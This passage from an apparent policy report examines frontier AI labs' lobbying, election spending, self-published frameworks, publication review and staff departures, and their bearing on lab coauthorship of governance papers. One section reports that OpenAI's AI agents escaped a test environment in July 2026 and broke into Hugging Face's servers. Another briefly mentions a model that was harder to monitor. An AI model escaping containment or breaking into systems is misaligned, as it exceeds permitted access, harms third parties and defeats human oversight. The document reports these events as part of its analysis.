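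The latest figures for the two younger labs are harder to compare. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.42 million. The gap probably consists of fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. A company's own filing should already include these fees, so adding the two can count some money twice. Totals for the older companies also vary. Raw Story gives Issue One's 2025 figure for Alphabet as $16.62 million, about 25 per cent more than the figure above.

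The amounts in the filings are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and cover only federal lobbying. The filings also don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 12 numbered bills, up from three in the first, and contacts with Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills. A reader would learn more about the company's positions from its two letters on SB 1047 than from all its federal filings.

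The table also leaves out state campaigns, lobbying in Brussels and donations to election campaigns. For example, it would not include money that OpenAI spends through the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee the company listed as "sponsored by OpenAI" in a California filing of January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Election spending

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. That is about twelve times the total in the table. Most of this money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, or through non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

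Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. Its best-known backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale also support it, according to the Brennan Center. Journalists often call the network OpenAI-backed. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) does so and describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. But Brockman's donation is not a donation from OpenAI, and the company can publicly support a law while he funds efforts to defeat the lawmaker who wrote it.

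In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million in its own name to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) covered the creation in April of AnthroPAC, a separate committee that takes voluntary contributions from employees of up to $5,000 a year each. Meta has also set up its own super PACs (Issue One, 2025).

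The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the state's main AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the federal election filings for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress.

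Leading the Future was much less active in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October and still reporting $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had spent money on the opposite side and had an interest in describing them that way.

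None of this spending can explain who wrote the *Science* paper or the first editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, nearly two years after the first version of the *Science* paper. At most, the elections made coauthorship more awkward from then on, since a lab employee who wrote in favour of a law like Bores's would have taken a side in a race that the employer's president was helping to fund.

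### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits or require developers to withhold a dangerous model.

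Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It had good reason to, since the bill is close to what its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 had requested, including the 15 days that developers normally have to report an incident. The similarity doesn't show that the letter produced the law, because the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had also recommended transparency, and the legislator who had just lost that bill needed one the governor would sign.

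OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor fought it as it had fought SB 1047. In a letter to Newsom on 12 August 2025, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both. The request would have let companies satisfy a binding state law by signing a voluntary code that they could later leave.

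Bores's RAISE Act passed the New York legislature in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had coauthored the May 2023 paper on model evaluation, complained that month that the bill was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then both welcomed it while asking Congress for a national law. Within months, Leading the Future, whose main donors included OpenAI's president, was spending heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. The company's public statement and its president's donations therefore give opposite impressions of OpenAI's position.

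The labs disagreed more openly about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many such rules. Amodei called the moratorium too blunt in The New York Times on 5 June and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. On 11 December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

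According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, OpenAI and the White House have since worked together on a further order, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, that sets up a voluntary framework. This is a far more direct role in writing policy than coauthoring a paper, and it would not appear in any author list.

### What the companies publish themselves

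Company documents began appearing in the same months as the coauthored papers. On 26 July 2023, twenty days after Anderljung and colleagues released *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on topics such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. These usually appear in the Forum's name, so the lab employees who contribute to them do not count as lab coauthors. Like the May 2023 paper on model evaluation, the Forum's publications mostly concern what developers should do.

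The labs have also published safety frameworks in their own names. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a lab will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic published its first on 19 September 2023, OpenAI on 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025, after promising at the Seoul summit to do so. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended in May 2023 that developers adopt internal policies of this kind, so lab staff may appear to be writing fewer proposals partly because they are carrying one out. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, an outside non-profit that tests models and is now called METR, for helping to develop its framework.

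Proposals to governments have fewer outside contributors. Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* on 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate rejected the moratorium, under the company's name and with no individual authors or outside signatories. It proposed that large developers publish a safety framework and a system card for each major model, certify that they were following the framework, and face penalties for lying about it. To spare small companies, it suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment.

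*Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed much of this two years and a day earlier. Anthropic's proposal added legal penalties for false statements but stopped well short of requiring a licence. An academic who had argued for licensing could have improved the proposal's wording but might not have wanted to sign it.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would have been even harder for an outsider to sign. Lehane sent it to the White House on 13 March, in reply to a public request for ideas about a national AI plan. It asked for relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and export policies that would spread American AI abroad. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency 22 months earlier. Few of OpenAI's outside coauthors from 2023 would have shared the company's new position, but OpenAI could publish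 it without persuading them first.

OpenAI's main policy paper of 2026, subtitled *Ideas to Keep People First*, proposed ways of sharing the gains from advanced AI, reducing the risks of the transition and widening access. The Revolving Door Project quotes a critic who called it "a sophisticated exercise in corporate reputation management" that helps the company fight oversight where it matters. That may be too harsh, since a company can sincerely hold a view about economic policy and also profit from it. But the critic does identify a risk that when a paper has no outside author, nobody involved has a reason to bring up what the company would rather leave out.

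Some recent company documents are written mainly for internal use. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft places human control above capability and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. The draft contains no proposals for governments, although a regulator could borrow from it.

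The most useful of these documents for a regulator is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. It discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

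SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as SB 1047 did. A rule that relied on that number alone could therefore miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Academics outside the company could not have established this, which is a strong reason for lab staff to write about regulation in some form. But readers have to take the figures on trust, and a paper written with outside researchers who had seen the training records would have been more persuasive.

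### The case for signing as a company

The labs can reasonably defend publishing under their own names. Readers know whose interests a letter on OpenAI's letterhead serves, and the letter doesn't rely on a university's credibility. Reporters can also quote it if the company later changes its position.

SB 53 has strengthened this defence. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its published framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That sum is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but a framework the state can enforce is still a firmer commitment than an employee coauthoring a paper.

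The defence applies only to what the companies do openly. The public learns very little from a quarterly filing that lists a bill without the company's position on it, and less from a donation that passes through a new Delaware corporation. A signed document also doesn't show which objections a company heard while writing it. Outside coauthors can at least refuse to sign, as the 17 without a lab affiliation could have done in July 2023.

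### Whether lobbying replaced coauthorship

The table shows that lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic grew steeply after 2023, when the best-known later documents had no lab coauthors. These amounts appear to support the substitution claim, but lobbying also grew fast during 2023, when lab staff were helping to write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. The biggest percentage rise was in 2023, at 66 per cent.

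Both younger labs were already lobbying in 2023. According to Legis1, an outside firm, Aquia Group, worked for Anthropic from March 2023, two months before the paper about model evaluation that Clark coauthored. Issue One gives a start date of March 2024, but that is when Anthropic's in-house registration took effect. OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 a year later, according to OpenSecrets. TIME reported on 20 June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Sixteen days after that report, four OpenAI employees coauthored a paper calling for regulation of such systems.

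Ithildin lists Akin Gump among the three outside firms that lobbied for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, and *Frontier AI Regulation* gives Akin Gump as the affiliation of two of its 24 authors. OpenAI may have hired the firm after the paper came out in July 2023, and the two authors may have had nothing to do with its work for OpenAI, so the overlap is not evidence that anyone wrote the paper as a lobbyist. It does suggest that the people who wrote proposals and the people who lobbied belonged to the same small professional community.

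Google and Microsoft are stronger evidence against the claim that lobbying replaced coauthorship. Both already had large lobbying operations in 2023, yet Google DeepMind supplied more authors than any other organisation for the May 2023 paper, and staff from both companies coauthored the July one. Their lobbying budgets have hardly changed since. Microsoft spent 2 per cent less in 2025 than in 2024, according to Issue One. Growth in lobbying therefore cannot explain any fall in the number of proposals their staff have coauthored since 2023.

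Lobbying at OpenAI and Anthropic more likely grew because the companies did. In 2023 they had little to lobby for beyond sensible AI rules. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 covers issues including export controls, energy supply, health care, children's online safety, defence procurement and the budget of the Census Bureau. OpenSecrets notes that the increase in OpenAI's lobbyists coincided with a surge in data centre construction. A policy researcher's paper on licensing would not have helped with most of these issues.

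The companies also used different staff for lobbying than for writing papers, so hiring lobbyists did not take researchers away from that work. Anthropic's filing lists seven lobbyists, including a former White House liaison to the Senate and a former deputy chief of staff to a member of Congress. OpenAI's hires in 2024 included Meghan Dorn, who had worked for Senator Lindsey Graham for five years.

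Company documents are more likely than lobbying to have replaced coauthored proposals, because they cover the same subjects and often draw on the same expertise. Anthropic's transparency proposal addresses issues that lab staff had written about with academics two years earlier. A policy researcher at Anthropic who wanted such a law in July 2025 could help write the company's version without negotiating with 20 outsiders. But the first frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum date from 2023, when coauthorship was common, so company documents did not simply replace joint papers. No lab employee is known to have dropped a joint paper because the company preferred to publish its own.

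## Publication review and departures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Publication review is a lab's internal process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing what staff want to publish. It can reduce coauthorship even if the lab doesn't forbid it. If managers take months to clear a draft, or ask for enough changes, an employee may stop joining outside papers or find a job with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's review limited what Miles Brundage, one of four people at the company who coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation*, could publish, and he named those limits among his reasons for leaving in October 2024.

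### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years, and he left two days later. He had led the company's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team. The team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the mental work people do.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI and found it hard to say which mattered most. First, he wanted more time and freedom for his own research. Second, he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about a place where you work every day. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought the company needed to fix, and he expected to have more effect on regulation from outside.

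The first reason involved publication review. OpenAI was so prominent, and its output "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on review. He thought it reasonable for companies to impose some constraints, and had worked on several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

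In the same post he listed six topics for his future research, including the regulation of frontier AI, and noted that he had published on all of them before and during his time at OpenAI. He did not describe a ban on any subject. He expected his angle on the topics to change, along with the speed at which he could share findings, and he hoped to publish another paper with the company. Slow review is a particular problem for joint papers because every outside coauthor has to wait for one company's reviewers, and the organisers may decide that the company's name isn't worth the delay.

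Some press accounts overstated the complaint. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage did suggest that the burden had grown, but he linked it to the company's fame and did not mention a change in the rules. Meyer also offered another explanation, that OpenAI had hired senior policy staff with political experience, including Chris Lehane, and that they had taken over parts of Brundage's work. Meyer thought the loss of Brundage's economics team might have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not say this, so it remains a guess.

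Brundage left on friendly terms and thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon for comments on a draft of his explanation for leaving. OpenAI offered his next organisation funding and early access to models, and assured him that it would not require prepublication review in return. He had not decided whether to accept. The company was apparently comfortable supporting policy research that it did not control and that did not carry its name, which fits a concern about its reputation better than a wish to silence him.

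Brundage also believed that working outside a company is more often better for policy research than for safety and security research. If other policy researchers at the labs agreed with him, writers of governance proposals would have left faster than writers of technical papers, even if publication review had not changed.

### Where the 2023 coauthors went

Brundage was the last of the four OpenAI coauthors to leave. The table covers all seven lab coauthors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, some of whom may have moved again since.

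| Coauthor | Lab in July 2023 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Joined the UK's AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and became its chief technology officer |
| Gillian Hadfield | OpenAI, alongside academic posts | Stopped advising OpenAI in 2023; moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Left by September 2024; became research director at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank |
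| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Left in October 2024; founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | No known departure |
| Lewis Ho | Google DeepMind | No known departure; still writing papers there in March 2024 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | No known departure |

OpenAI lost all four of its coauthors within 16 months of the paper's release, while there is no sign that Google DeepMind or Microsoft lost any of theirs. Most of these departures can be explained without publication review. Leung went to a new government body that was recruiting people with her background, and Hadfield had been a professor throughout. Only Brundage is on record as finding the review too heavy.

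All four kept working on AI governance or law, so their moves can distort a count of lab coauthors. If the same 24 people had signed the July 2023 paper again in November 2024, and only these four had changed affiliation, lab coauthors would have fallen from seven to three, or from 29 to 12.5 per cent of the total, without anyone becoming less willing to write.

Departures alone cannot end a practice that a company wants to continue, because it can hire replacements. OpenAI hired at least one, Yonadav Shavit, who had worked on the July paper as a contractor. Counting him would bring the hypothetical share back up to 17 per cent. Any fall in coauthorship at Google DeepMind and Microsoft since 2023 needs a different explanation, because the employees who had coauthored proposals apparently stayed.

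### What happened to the policy research teams

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic research group, which Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The remaining staff joined other teams, and Brundage arranged for some projects to pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was building. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage on governance left soon afterwards and told staff that there no longer seemed to be a place inside OpenAI for this kind of research.

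OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief futurist and the heads of ethics and safety among the people leaving. Axios attributed the company's recent changes mainly to strategy, as OpenAI tried to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

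The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

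A dedicated policy research team gives its members a manager who wants their papers published and will argue for them in review. After the team breaks up, its former members may report to managers who have no use for a paper on licensing. This could have reduced coauthorship at OpenAI from late 2024. The changes of 2026 came too late to affect the *Science* paper or the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, and published accounts describe them as strategic and organisational, with no connection to publishing.

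### Legal, commercial and reputational review

A company may hold back a paper for legal, commercial or reputational reasons. Legal reviewers look for confidential information, breaches of contract and statements that could hurt the company in court. Commercial review is meant to keep useful knowledge from competitors, and reputational review concerns how the paper will make the company look to customers, regulators and the press.

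Governance proposals usually contain few trade secrets, so commercial review should rarely stop them. Reputational review is much more likely to, because an employee may be asking governments for rules that the employer opposes or pointing out risks in its products. Current and former staff have described commercial review at Google DeepMind and reputational review at OpenAI. The evidence of legal restrictions mostly concerns what people could say after leaving and how they handled confidential information.

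Labs also cite safety as a reason for publishing less, since a paper on making models more capable can help people who would misuse them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Policy papers should therefore have been among the last to be restricted.

In February 2023, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its design or training data, citing competition and safety. Yet employees of both companies coauthored the governance papers of May and July. Commercial secrecy was already growing when coauthorship was most visible, so it is a poor explanation for a later decline.

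### Unwelcome findings at OpenAI

As early as autumn 2023, Altman objected to a governance paper coauthored by Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who worked at CSET. The October paper was about how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. Toner and her coauthors contrasted the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Meyer recalls that Altman's complaint to Toner became public after the board removed him that November and he returned.

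The dispute with Toner shows that OpenAI's chief executive treated implied criticism in a policy paper as a problem for the company only three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* and before SB 1047 was introduced. Toner was not an OpenAI employee and did not need the company's approval, so this was not publication review. But an employee who heard about the dispute would have had good reason to be careful about what to sign.

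Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on publishing and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over it. He estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo was a prominent critic of OpenAI, so his account should carry less weight on its own than that of Brundage, who was much more sympathetic to the company. The two accounts are compatible, however, and Brundage may have had such reviewers in mind when he wrote about "different angles".

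Tom Cunningham, an economist in OpenAI's economic research group, which had once been part of Brundage's team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" of OpenAI. WIRED reported the message that December, along with claims from people close to the team that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), citing WIRED, adds that at least one other member of the team had left.

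OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work showed both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world".

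These positions are compatible, because OpenAI could publish more economic research than before and still be selective about which findings it publishes. Kwon's argument gives it a reason to be selective, since a company that sees itself as responsible for the consequences of AI will also consider the consequences of a paper about AI, which a university would not normally ask its economists to do.

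OpenAI's reporting lines make the concern more plausible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane had sent OpenAI's 2025 letters on regulation to the White House and Governor Newsom. The economists studying AI's effects on jobs therefore worked for the executive who made OpenAI's case to governments. This does not show that Lehane changed or stopped a paper, but researchers under him could easily guess which results would be welcome.

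WIRED's account relies mostly on anonymous sources and concerns one team's research on economic effects. Nobody in these reports describes OpenAI refusing to approve a proposal for regulation. If the company was cautious about publishing bad news on jobs, it would probably have been at least as cautious about a paper asking for laws it opposed. But this is an inference from economic research to regulatory proposals, and Brundage's record of publishing on regulation weakens it.

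Cunningham now works on how to measure AI capabilities, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. Like Brundage, he moved to a non-profit and kept working on related questions.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so the claim is better supported than any single resignation message.

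Under the new rules, scientists had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI. They also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the newspaper's report. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design that Google scientists published in 2017 and that OpenAI and other competitors used to build their language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

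Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with a six-month delay, since teams could still publish afterward.

The embargo is a commercial measure, because half a year is a long head start in this industry. Some of the blocked papers seem to have been held back more for reputational reasons. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites scientists who said the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the work on OpenAI's models would have given away no advantage. According to the Financial Times, the worry in one such case was that publication would look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that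 it blocked papers about security flaws.

The reported rules covered strategic research on generative AI, not policy papers, so they would not normally apply to an argument for licensing or incident reporting. However, a paper comparing how well labs test their models might meet the same objections as the blocked comparisons, and the need to convince several colleagues could delay almost any paper.

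Delay would damage a governance proposal more than most technical papers. California's legislature passed SB 1047 less than seven months after Senator Wiener introduced it, so a paper about the bill would have been nearly useless after a six-month embargo. Reviewers could have kept lab staff out of legislative debates by applying a similar embargo to policy work, without rejecting any drafts, though there is no evidence that they did.

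The report appeared more than 17 months after the first version of the *Science* paper. The rules may have predated the report, but Ho and Barnhart coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation* after Google had begun withholding more of its research.

### Restrictions on former staff

OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused, as Kokotajlo had, could lose shares they had already earned.

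Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company.

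On 4 June, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter on confidentiality agreements. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevented criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

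A company could meet all four demands and still use publication review to stop an employee from signing a governance proposal under its name, because the signatories asked for a right to warn the public, not a right to publish as OpenAI or Google staff.

The exit agreements are also a weak explanation for missing lab coauthors. They applied to people who had left and so no longer counted as lab coauthors. Such an agreement might have kept a former employee from describing OpenAI's failings in a think-tank paper, but not from supporting regulation in general. Lab staff also coauthored the 2023 papers while OpenAI was still using the agreements. OpenAI abandoned the agreements in May 2024, so the restriction weakened during the period when coauthorship is supposed to have declined.

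### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, examine internal records of the incident. METR published a report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

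The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. That day, OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had found that the three researchers handled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that this had broken the trust their work required (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and denied being the source of a news report about a new model that was harder to monitor. They also said the abrupt dismissals had left colleagues unsure what OpenAI now allowed.

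Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and he understood that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work. He said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He wrote on X that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations during the call in which he was fired. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as calling the dismissals "pretextual".

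The accusation against Wang concerned an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and said she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, saying that they "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. It also said that it agreed with their recommendations and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety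 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give further details of what they had done.

Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

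Someone passing on secrets would use disappearing messages, but so would a security-conscious researcher discussing a sensitive investigation. Without the messages or a specific charge, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach, used a minor one as an excuse, or applied a rule it had not made clear. The three cases differ, so the answer may not be the same for all of them.

None of the three lost a job over a paper, so the dismissals are not evidence about publication review. The dismissals matter to coauthorship because coauthors exchange drafts and describe what they know, often before anyone has approved anything. Wang did this as an OpenAI intern in 2019, when she worked on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. An employee who watched the events of October 2026 might reasonably avoid similar work, whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out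 clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help any employee who wanted to coauthor a proposal.

Any deterrent effect began in October 2026. It may reduce coauthorship in 2027, but it cannot have caused a decline that people had noticed two years earlier.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Much less information is public about publication review at Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company said it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. That policy also protects trade secrets, but it gives no reason to hold back a governance proposal.

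Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used agreements that stopped some departing employees from criticising it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this in July 2024, after the controversy at OpenAI. He said the company was removing such terms from its standard severance agreements and would not enforce the ones people had already signed.

eWeek contrasts OpenAI's reported caution about job losses with the repeated warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could automate much white-collar work. The contrast is real, but a chief executive decides what the company says, and his freedom to speak tells us little about an employee's. Samuel Marks's September 2026 thread on extinction risk is better evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak about risks, though it was a personal post and not a paper under the company's name.

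The lack of public complaints about Anthropic's review could mean that the process is lenient, or that reviewers and researchers seldom disagree because warnings about AI risk fit the company's public position. A paper by Anthropic staff in favour of government licences would be a more demanding test, since the company's transparency proposal left licences out.

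## Governance papers since 2024 that lab staff did coauthor

Lab staff continued to coauthor governance papers after 2023. At least eight documents published between February 2024 and July 2026 name current employees of frontier labs among their authors or contributors, and three of these documents mainly advise governments. The eight were chosen because they are prominent and seemed likely to contradict the claim of a decline, so they are examples of what lab employees could still sign. Because they are not a random sample, it is harder to test whether staff coauthored less often or on less sensitive subjects.

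### Papers that advise governments

The best counterexample is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 February 2024, a week after Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. In it, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained how governments could regulate AI through the chips used to train it. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can measure how much computing power someone has, and a few companies dominate key steps in chip production. A government could therefore require developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, or join other countries in keeping a register of chips. More drastically, it could require several parties to consent to risky training runs.

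Five of the paper's 19 authors (26 per cent) listed OpenAI as an affiliation: Girish Sastry, Miles Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. O'Keefe also listed the Institute for Law & AI, and counting him as half lowers the lab share to 24 per cent. Both figures are close to the 29 per cent for *Frontier AI Regulation*, published seven months earlier. Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI on that paper but the University of Toronto on this one. If she had still been at OpenAI, the share would have been 32 per cent, so there is no sign here that OpenAI's researchers had pulled back by early 2024. However, all five lab authors came from one company, whereas the 2023 paper also had authors from Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

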